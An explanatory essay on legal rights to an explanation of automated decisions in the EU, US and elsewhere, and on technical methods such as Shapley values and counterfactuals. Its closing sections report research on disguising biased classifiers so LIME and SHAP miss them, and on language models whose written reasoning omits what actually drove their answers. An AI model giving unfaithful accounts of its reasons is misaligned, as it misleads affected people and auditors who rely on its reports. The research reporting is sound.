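The CJEU first had to settle who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The question arose in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which details it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

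The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score already counted as an automated decision.

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

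The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it had decided nothing. The bank would have to explain it but generally wouldn't have the information. The loan applicant's bank and its software supplier divide responsibility and evidence in much the same way. The ruling closes part of that gap by putting the duty to explain on the company that did the calculation.

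The ruling doesn't close the whole gap. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. A scoring company could argue that its own customers treat the score as one factor among several, and a rejected applicant would find that hard to disprove.

The ruling also probably wouldn't apply to the credit bureau in the loan example, because the bureau sent the bank a list of debts and made no prediction. The bank still owes the applicant an explanation, because it refused her without anyone reading her application and so made an automated decision of its own. She can also ask the bureau for the data it holds under her name.

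The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company breaks the law by making such a decision without a valid exception, even if nobody objects. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU sent that question back to the Wiesbaden court, according to the law firm Michalsons.

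### What the explanation has to contain

SCHUFA established who owes the information, and the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) established how much of it they owe. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret.

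In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not help her understand her score. The information it sent her even indicated that her credit standing was very good. When she tried to have the judgment enforced, Vienna's city authorities decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing more since losing the case.

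CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had told her the truth.

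The CJEU did not require all of this, but it found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. It reasoned that people are given information about an automated decision mainly so that they can use their Article 22 rights to express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The CJEU cited Recital 71 in support. This fits the limited role that Wachter and colleagues allowed recitals, though they had expected a different result.

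However complex its system is, a company must therefore explain to the person the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula isn't enough, nor is a description of every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

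The words "actually applied" mattered in CK's case. If the agency had shown her a favourable profile and sent the phone operator an unfavourable one, it had to explain the difference. An invented account of how the system might have worked would not comply, however clear it was. (Whether technical methods can reliably produce a true account is another matter.)

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

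The CJEU largely agreed with Selbst and Powles. It found the right in the provisions they had relied on and, like them, tied the explanation to what the person needs to do with it. The court also held that the right covers the result of a specific decision, which Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR did not cover. But they correctly argued that any such right would be narrow, and in practice that may matter more to most people.

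### How far the ruling would help the loan applicant

Suppose the applicant asks her bank for the logic behind its refusal, and the bank replies that she would have qualified with €4,000 less debt. A court might well accept this as an explanation, although it would not expose the mistake.

She can also ask for the data. The CJEU pointed out that the general right of access in Article 15 lets people check whether their data are correct, separately from the right to information about the logic. The bank would then have to show her the €9,400 of unpaid debts, and she would know that the figure was wrong. She should ask for both. The bank has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. If it ignores her, the data protection authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

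She has to ask, though. The GDPR doesn't require a refusal letter to include an individual explanation, so someone who accepts the letter without asking will never see the data.

A bigger limitation is the word "solely". According to Selbst and Powles, Wachter and colleagues suggested that even trivial human involvement might take a decision outside Article 22. In draft guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities took the stricter view that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A loan officer who clicks "confirm" after four seconds would probably not meet that standard.

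But if the officer spends ten minutes on the file and the score still sways her, the decision is no longer solely automated. The applicant keeps her right to see her data but may lose her right to learn how the score worked. This is strange, because the model may have influenced both refusals equally. Two newer EU laws are meant to address this problem.

### The right to an explanation of a credit assessment

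The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment of an applicant's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also express their view and ask for a review.

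The directive requires only that the assessment "involves" automated processing, so the loan applicant has this right even if an officer made the final decision. The lender must also tell her, when it rejects her, that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a human assessment. If it rejected her because of what it found in a credit database, it must give her the result of that search and the details of the database, free of charge and without waiting for her to ask. That information would probably have exposed the mistake within days.

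However, a directive works through national law. If her country hasn't yet passed the necessary legislation, she generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank. She may be able to complain to a national authority, and she still has her rights under the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives a similar right well beyond credit. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers areas such as hiring, credit, education and migration. Article 86 excludes the systems in point 2 of the list, which are used in critical infrastructure.

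Article 86 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so a job applicant could use Article 86 after a recruiter read her CV and rejected her partly because software had ranked it low.

She makes her request to the employer, as the system's deployer, not to the company that built the software. The employer owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 sets no deadline. It also doesn't mention the underlying data, so an employer might explain that the software ranked her low without showing her the data it used. She would have to request her data under the GDPR.

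Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the AI Act also leaves the GDPR intact. People would therefore mostly use the GDPR for a fully automated refusal, and they would use the credit directive for a consumer loan. Article 86 is most useful when a person uses AI to help make decisions about jobs, education or public benefits. EU and national law can also create exceptions to it.

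### Has Article 86 started to apply?

On paper, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act applies in general from that date, with listed exceptions. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended list, and Article 86 isn't on it. This summer's amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* states that the amendments did not change the date of any obligation they didn't specifically address.

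Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. One could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until that date, so nobody has a right under Article 86 before then. One could also argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already includes credit and hiring, and that this is enough for the right to apply. The second argument seems reasonable, since the legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 and did not.

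Article 111, which exempts older systems, is a further obstacle. As worded, the exemption applies to the whole Act except the bans on certain uses of AI, and it exempts deployers as well as developers. Every system that employers and banks use today was on the market before December 2027. Read literally, then, Article 86 gives nobody an enforceable right yet, and even after 2027 it would mostly cover new or significantly changed systems.

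A court might read Article 111 more narrowly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, presents the exemption as a way for suppliers to keep selling an unchanged product without new obligations. That purpose hardly requires suspending Article 86, since an employer can tell an applicant why it rejected her without redesigning its software. Still, the wording of Article 111 favors the broader reading. Unless a court or the Commission rejects that reading, a job applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

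### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has rules on explaining credit refusals that are much older than the GDPR. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. These rules apply whether a person or a model made the decision. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, partly because lenders who have to state their reasons find it harder to discriminate.

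A lender must name the factors that counted most against an applicant, not just say that her score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor hurt her. It can list "length of residence", for example, without telling her whether she had lived at her address for too short a time or what would have been long enough.

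Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would help the loan applicant more. If a lender refuses an applicant because of information from a credit bureau, it must name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute any mistakes. She doesn't need to suspect an error or understand the model to receive this notice. If her file has been mixed up with that of another woman with the same name, the notice is more useful to her than a good explanation of the algorithm.

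The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator in this area, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how these duties apply to AI. The Bureau said that lenders can't use a model if it is too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for its decisions, and that they can't pick the nearest reason from a standard form if it isn't the real one. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on guidance.

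### Colorado's new law

Colorado will extend a similar duty beyond credit. SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law covers decisions about education, employment, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services.

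Colorado's law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This test is broader than the one in New York City's law on hiring software. Colorado employers will still be the first to judge whether the law covers them, but they will have less room to argue that it doesn't.

Deployers must announce in advance that they use such a tool. If the outcome is adverse, they must send the person a plain-language explanation of the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. They must tell the person how to request more information about the system and its inputs, and how to use their rights to correct inaccurate data and seek human review. An offer on much worse terms can count as adverse, so someone who gets a loan at an unusually high interest rate may also be owed an explanation. Deployers don't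 have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

The law replaces a 2024 act that Colorado repealed before it took effect. The old act would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data it processed. It would also have imposed wider duties, including impact assessments and a duty of care to prevent discrimination. Businesses complained about the burden, and Polis had criticised the act's complexity when he signed it.

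The source of the data mattered most to the loan applicant. The old act would have required the bank to tell her what it was, but under the new one the letter might only include instructions for requesting it. The state's attorney general must issue rules on the content of these notices by 1 January 2027, and could reduce the difference by requiring deployers to name their data sources.

The law excludes some uses, such as fraud prevention, and treats insurers that follow Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms as generally compliant. Lenders that already send notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act may be able to adapt those instead of writing separate ones.

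A legal challenge could delay all this. Elon Musk's company x.AI sued to block the 2024 act, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being. The federal court's order, which also covers any replacement law, protects companies from enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for a preliminary injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine reported after the signing that x.AI had signalled that it would file a new request. If the court grants it, the law will start later. If the court has not ruled by January, the law could take effect but be unenforceable at first, because only the attorney general can enforce it and individuals can't sue under it.

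### Britain, Quebec and Brazil

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Article 22 generally restricted solely automated decisions, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows most of them if safeguards are in place. The strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must give them information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

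The British act doesn't specify how detailed that information must be. British courts may take account of the CJEU's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet but don't have to follow them, because both came after Brexit. A British applicant could reasonably use the CJEU's argument that people can't contest a decision they don't understand, but she can't yet count on winning.

Quebec's privacy law is more explicit. Since September 2023, it has required businesses to tell people when a decision about them is based exclusively on automated processing. On request, a business must also disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and principal factors that led to the decision. The loan applicant would learn both the €9,400 figure and that it decided the outcome, which is close to what she needs.

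Brazil's data protection law lets people request clear information about the criteria and procedures behind a solely automated decision, but companies can withhold trade secrets. If a company does so, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination, though the audit wouldn't give the person who asked an explanation.

### The rights compared

These rights differ more in scope than in content. Most entitle people to some account of the reasons or logic behind a decision, but some apply only when no human was meaningfully involved, and others apply only to credit decisions.

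| Law | Trigger | What the person can get | Deadline | Main exceptions | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A solely automated decision with significant effects, and a request | Her data, and the procedure and principles actually applied | One month; up to three for complex requests | Trade secrets and other people's data, as weighed by an authority or court | Data protection authorities and courts |
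| Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment involving automated processing, and a request | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | None set for the explanation | Mortgages; loans over €100,000 | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, and a request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None set | Rights that other EU law already provides; probably most older systems | National market surveillance authorities |
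| US federal credit law | Refusal of credit | Specific principal reasons; the name of any credit bureau used | 30 days from a completed application | Doesn't cover other kinds of decision | Federal agencies; applicants can sue over missing reasons |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An adverse outcome that a tool materially influenced | The decision, the tool's role, and how to request more | 30 days | Fraud prevention; most healthcare bodies; insurers under separate rules | Attorney general only |
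| UK GDPR after the 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | None set; one month for access requests | Limited exemptions in data protection law | Information Commissioner and courts |
| Quebec's privacy law | An exclusively automated decision, and a request | Her data, the reasons and the principal factors | None set for the explanation | Decisions in which a person took part | Quebec's privacy commission |
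| Brazil's data protection law | A solely automated decision, and a request | The criteria and procedures used | None set for the explanation | Trade secrets, which may lead to an audit | National data protection authority |

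## Can technical methods produce explanations that are true and useful?

Technical methods can explain a simple model exactly. For a complex model, they usually produce an approximation that depends on choices the company makes. Even an exact explanation covers only what the model did with its inputs, so it can be true when the decision is wrong. The EU's top court requires companies to tell people the procedure "actually applied" to their data. The example of a refused loan shows how far the main methods can meet that requirement.

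### A model small enough to work through by hand

Suppose the bank scores applicants with a formula that uses only three facts:

score = 2 × income (in €10,000s) − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

The bank approves anyone who scores 5 or more. The refused applicant earns €30,000, her credit file shows two missed payments, and she has lived at her address for one year. Her score is 6 − 6 + 1 = 1.

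She can't tell from the formula alone why she failed. Her income earned her six points, which seems good on its own but is below the average applicant's eight. Any explanation has to compare her with somebody. *Shapley values* compare her with another applicant and divide the difference in their scores among the three facts. A *counterfactual explanation* compares her with a slightly different version of herself, whom the bank would have accepted.

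### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. When they are used to explain a model, its inputs take the place of the members.

The method needs a reference applicant. Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000, has one missed payment and has lived at the same address for three years, which gives a score of 8 − 3 + 3 = 8. The refused applicant scored seven points less. To divide up those seven points, the bank starts with the average applicant's details and switches them to hers one at a time:

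- income, from €40,000 to €30,000: 2 × (3 − 4) = −2
- missed payments, from one to two: −3 × (2 − 1) = −3
- years at address, from three to one: 1 − 3 = −2

The contributions add up to −7. Missed payments contributed most, so the bank would probably list them first in its letter.

The order of the switches makes no difference here because the formula simply adds its terms. In most machine-learning models the effect of one input depends on the others, so the method averages over every possible order. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for the contribution of input *j*, where *F* is the set of all inputs:

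φⱼ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{j} of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

*S* is a group of inputs that the bank has already switched, and v(S) is the model's output after those switches. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before *j*. Some versions average over many reference applicants instead of using one.

The order starts to matter if the bank explains its decision instead of the score. Suppose an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Switching any one detail of the average applicant leaves a score of 5 or 6, which is still an approval. Switching a second detail always lowers the score to 3 or 4, which is a refusal. Whichever detail comes second therefore accounts for the whole change from approval to refusal. Each detail comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of −1/3. Missed payments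 no longer stand out, although the model and the applicant are the same as before.

Shapley's method is the only one that satisfies four conditions at once. The contributions add up to the whole difference, inputs with identical effects get equal contributions, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and if a model is the sum of two others, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two. These conditions don't determine which reference applicant to use, or whether to explain the score or the decision.

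Exact calculation also becomes slow as inputs are added. Three inputs can form eight groups, but 20 can form more than a million, so a popular program called SHAP estimates the values from a sample. Another program, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results.

### Choosing the reference applicant

The bank can change its main reason for refusing the applicant by comparing her with someone else.

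| Reference applicant | Their score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average: €40,000, one missed payment, three years | 8 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Just approved: €40,000, two missed payments, three years | 5 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Just approved: €30,000, one missed payment, two years | 5 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Strong: €50,000, no missed payments, eight years | 18 | −4 | −6 | −7 |

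Every row is correct, but a letter with room for one reason would give missed payments as the reason in two cases and her short time at the address in another. With the first just-approved reference, the letter would not mention missed payments at all.

American lenders face this choice whenever they use Shapley values to write the reasons in a refusal notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, calculates each factor's Shapley value, and reports the largest. The Wells Fargo researchers considered several references but illustrated the procedure with a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every input.

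Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because the notice should explain why an applicant failed to qualify, not why she isn't among the best. One of the two example methods in the official commentary on American credit rules supports this, using the averages of applicants at or slightly above the passing score; the other uses the averages of all applicants. The argument is convincing, but it still leaves lenders a choice of reference. Both just-approved applicants in the table score exactly 5, yet using one of them removes the missed payments from the explanation. A regulator could prevent this by requiring lenders to choose a reference in advance and use it for everyone.

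### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, the bank looks for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real one, x, and gets the desired result:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 5

Here *f* is the scoring formula and *d* is a measure of distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 to help people understand, contest and change decisions without having to understand the model.

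The refused applicant needs four more points, and she could have got them in several ways:

- an income of €50,000: 10 − 6 + 1 = 5
- five years at her address: 6 − 6 + 5 = 5
- no missed payments: 6 − 0 + 1 = 7
- one missed payment and two years at her address: 6 − 3 + 2 = 5

Removing only one missed payment would give her 4, so the bank would still refuse her.

To find the "closest" of these, the bank has to decide how many euros of income are equivalent to a year at an address. If a year counts as €10,000, raising her income by €20,000 is a smaller change than staying four more years. If a year counts as €2,000, staying is the smaller change. Nothing in the model determines this rate, so whoever sets up the software has to choose it.

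The closest change may also be one the person can't make. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes ordinary counterfactuals from *actionable recourse*, which includes only changes a person can make. For example, a loan applicant may be able to cancel a credit card but can't become younger. Software that gives only actionable advice would leave out missed payments, because nobody can undo them. In the loan case, the applicant would then not see the one counterfactual likely to make her check her credit file.

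Even actionable advice assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppose the bank tells her that she needs an income of €50,000, and she finds a job in another city that pays it. When she moves, her years at the address fall to zero, so her new score is 10 − 6 + 0 = 4 and she still can't get the loan.

### A true explanation of a wrong decision

Suppose that both missed payments belong to the other woman with the same name. All the calculations above still describe the model correctly, but with the right file the applicant would have scored 7, and the bank would have approved her. If only one of the payments was an error, her correct score is 4. The refusal would then stand, but she would need only one more year at her address instead of four.

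Neither method can detect the error, because both take the inputs as given. But they can affect how likely she is to notice it herself. If the letter lists missed payments first, she will object, because she knows she has never missed one. If it discusses her income or address instead, she may well accept it.

Shanklin and colleagues show that Shapley values can hide an error even with a good reference. In their example, a higher score means more risk. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 together, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and credit applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was wrong,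 the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by what would happen if it alone were corrected doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies to anyone with either of two faults, an applicant with both would keep the penalty after correcting one, so the ranking would list neither fault. Shanklin and colleagues therefore propose no replacement rule. A simpler protection is to print the values the model used beside the reasons, so that the applicant can check the values regardless of how the bank ranked the reasons.

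### What counts as a faithful explanation?

A *faithful explanation* reflects what actually produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. Faithfulness is hard to measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established tests of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they trace the disagreement among eight tests to different assumptions about what an explanation means.

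Two of these tests are easy to confuse. An explanation is *sufficient* if the reasons it lists would have produced the result by themselves, and *comprehensive* if the result would have changed without them. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a bankruptcy or a court judgment for debt, and an applicant has both. A letter that mentions only the bankruptcy is sufficient, since the bankruptcy alone would have led to a refusal. But it is not comprehensive, because without the bankruptcy the bank would still have refused her for the court judgment.

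Some researchers have concluded from such disagreements that the tests are too unreliable to use. Shanklin and colleagues reply that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that the people setting the test have to specify what it means for each use. This seems right, and an auditor can ask the bank to specify whether it means "these facts were enough to refuse you" or "without these facts we would have approved you". The applicant in this example needs to know about the court judgment too, or she will spend months disputing a bankruptcy and get nothing for it. The proof shows that the tests can disagree, but not how often they do for real credit models.

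Explanations can also be unstable. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026), a tiny change in an application can produce a very different explanation even when the model's prediction stays the same, and this is unavoidable when a simple model approximates a complex one. That is a fair criticism of LIME, which also depends on random samples, but it doesn't apply to every explanation produced after a decision. For example, if the loan applicant earned one euro more, her exact Shapley value for income would change by only 0.0002.

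### When the explainer has something to hide

The bank chooses the method, the reference applicant and the measure of distance, and may choose them with a lawsuit in mind. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that when the company and the person receiving the explanation have opposing interests, the company can use the ambiguity of these methods to select an explanation that is hard to contest. A bank that wanted fewer disputes about credit files could use the just-approved reference that gives missed payments a value of zero.

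A company can also build a system that these methods will explain falsely. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants to build classifiers that decided by race or gender alone, then disguised them. Standard versions of LIME and SHAP gave innocuous explanations that did not identify race or gender as important. In the loan data, a classifier that used only gender could appear to judge applicants by their loan payments relative to income.

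The deception is possible because both programs test the model on artificial applications, which it may treat differently from real ones. Researchers are still working on defences against these attacks, including *SHLIME* (2025). An auditor can take a simpler precaution by comparing the explanations with the bank's logged decisions about real people.

Popoola and Sheppard go further, concluding from a survey of more than 300 publications that explanations produced after the fact are structurally unable to certify that a model reasons fairly. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The bank approves both, so an audit of approval rates finds nothing wrong. But the model penalises one more heavily for her debts and gives the other more credit for his income. If both borrowed more, she might be refused first.

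Their conclusion is persuasive for an auditor who can only query a model and must infer its reasoning from the outputs, but it is too pessimistic about one who can read a model as small as the loan formula. She can see that the formula has no term for sex and gives every euro of income the same weight. She would still have to check whether an input such as years at the address is a proxy for something else.

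### Explanation or justification?

Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *How should AI decisions be explained?*, reviewed European and German law on data protection, on product safety and liability, and on the plausibility checks that people such as company directors must make before relying on advice. They found that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that existing methods don't fully meet these requirements. The most serious gap is that nobody can guarantee that an explanation is correct. They also doubted that counterfactuals would be enough by themselves.

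Later work has reached similar conclusions. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (*The explanation dialogues*, 2025) asked legal experts to judge several kinds of explanation in a credit case, and no single method could be said to comply with the GDPR. The experts gave their views before the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so they might be more definite today. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how faithful, robust and simple their explanations are, and finds a gap between what the methods offer and what the AI Act requires.

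Some scholars want the law to rely less on such explanations. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) questions whether machine-generated explanations can serve the purposes of giving reasons in law, such as respecting people's autonomy and giving them due process. It urges policymakers to look for alternatives. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls legal rights to an explanation reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are so different.

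Górski's alternative is "justifiable" AI. Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery*, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the *context of justification*, which is how they defend it. We expect a judge to justify a ruling with the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not with a report of which neurons fired during the trial. Górski thinks a bank should give its customers the same kind of justification, and that sending them weights and formulas instead creates a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies but the customer learns nothing useful.

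Górski's evidence comes partly from earlier studies in which lawyers were shown passages of a legal text that explanation software had highlighted as the biggest influences on a model's classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts and arguments, were unsure how to interpret the highlighting, and tax lawyers found it completely unlike the material they normally worked with. Most borrowers would probably struggle with such output too, though they might find a list of reasons for refusing a loan easier to follow.

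Górski is right that a Shapley value of −3 is a poor explanation to send a customer. But the justification that would replace it is meant to persuade, and a bank can write a persuasive one without checking what its model did. The letter might argue that two missed payments are a sound reason to refuse credit, cite the lending rules, and satisfy every requirement on Górski's list, even though the model rejected the application for a different reason. A language model could write thousands of such letters. Górski suggests using one to write justifications, but with technical explanations as input and logical rules as a constraint, because it might otherwise invent facts. The constraint seems essential. The bank needs the technical explanation to establish what the model did, and then a justification in ordinary language that it can check against that explanation.

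### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by making important decisions only with *interpretable models*, which people can read without a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that if a simplified explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in nine cases out of ten is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell.

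The three-term loan formula is a model of this kind. With the formula, the applicant could recalculate her score by hand and work out what would happen if the bank removed the missed payments, without relying on the bank's choice of reference or counterfactual. She would still need to see her data. Górski also notes that even an interpretable model takes some expertise to understand, and few applicants could follow a formula with 200 terms.

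The main dispute is whether simple models predict less accurately than complex ones. Rudin considers this common belief a myth for structured data with meaningful variables, such as the columns of a credit file. She cites a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts. Popoola and Sheppard take the opposite view, that there is a deep tension between fairness, accuracy and explainability that isn't just an engineering problem.

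Whether a readable model can match an opaque one probably depends on the data. No short formula can match a large neural network at reading X-rays. Credit files are much closer to the kind of data Rudin has in mind, and Górski reports research showing that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. Suppose a bank decides 20,000 applications a year. If an opaque model is right one percentage point more often, it prevents 200 wrong decisions, which may be worth some loss of readability. If the gain is a tenth of a point, it prevents 20, and the bank could easily miss that many errors that a readable model would have helped someone notice. It seems reasonable to expect a bank to measure the difference on its own data before using an opaque model.

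Leonelli thinks Rudin's advice is out of date in many fields because organisations now build their services on language models, which a decision tree can't replace. Leonelli proposes the *Glassbox Framework*, in which a language model extracts the facts from an application and a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, draws the conclusion. Experts would specify the network in advance. For a welfare claim, it would always include employment, income, residency and contributions. If the extracted facts were inconsistent, the network would trigger a second reading of the documents by the language model. A claimant could then challenge a particular link in the diagram.

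This design records how the system reached its conclusion, which is an advantage over an explanation composed later. But Leonelli describes a design and a worked scenario, not a tested system, and acknowledges that nobody has solved how to translate ordinary language into the network's variables. If the language model misreads a claimant's letter in a plausible way, the system might refuse the claim and produce a transparent record of reasoning based on that misreading. A bank needs this design less than a welfare office does, because most of the information it needs about a borrower is already numerical.

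### Can language models report their own reasons?

A language model can explain its decision in prose, and today's models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Either is far easier to read than a Shapley value, but both are outputs of the model and may not reflect what produced the decision.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning gave other justifications for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern. Similarly, a model that marked down a loan applicant because of her name might give her debts as the reason.

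Models trained to reason at length did better but still performed poorly. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the percentages are out of date, but the experiments still show that a clear and relevant chain of reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

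*Follow the Norm* argues that a model's stated reasons are useful evidence for an audit even if the model composes them after the fact. In Bovens's definition of accountability, a forum judges the account that an actor gives, not the actor's hidden thoughts. The paper applies this definition to AI by treating the system as a "proxy actor", without suggesting that it bears moral responsibility. It also argues that the stated reasons reveal the model's priorities and can help to trace harmful behaviour back to its training.

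To test this, they trained versions of three small open models on examples that either followed or broke norms of fairness. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In half, an assistant discovers a secret that its user is hiding from a partner. In the other half, an administrator sees an unqualified candidate get a job through favouritism. The norm-breaking training shifted the models' reasons from safety towards self-interest, such as avoiding consequences. Some reasons kept the vocabulary of safety, for example by describing concealment as "setting boundaries". An operator's instructions could suppress these patterns or bring them out.

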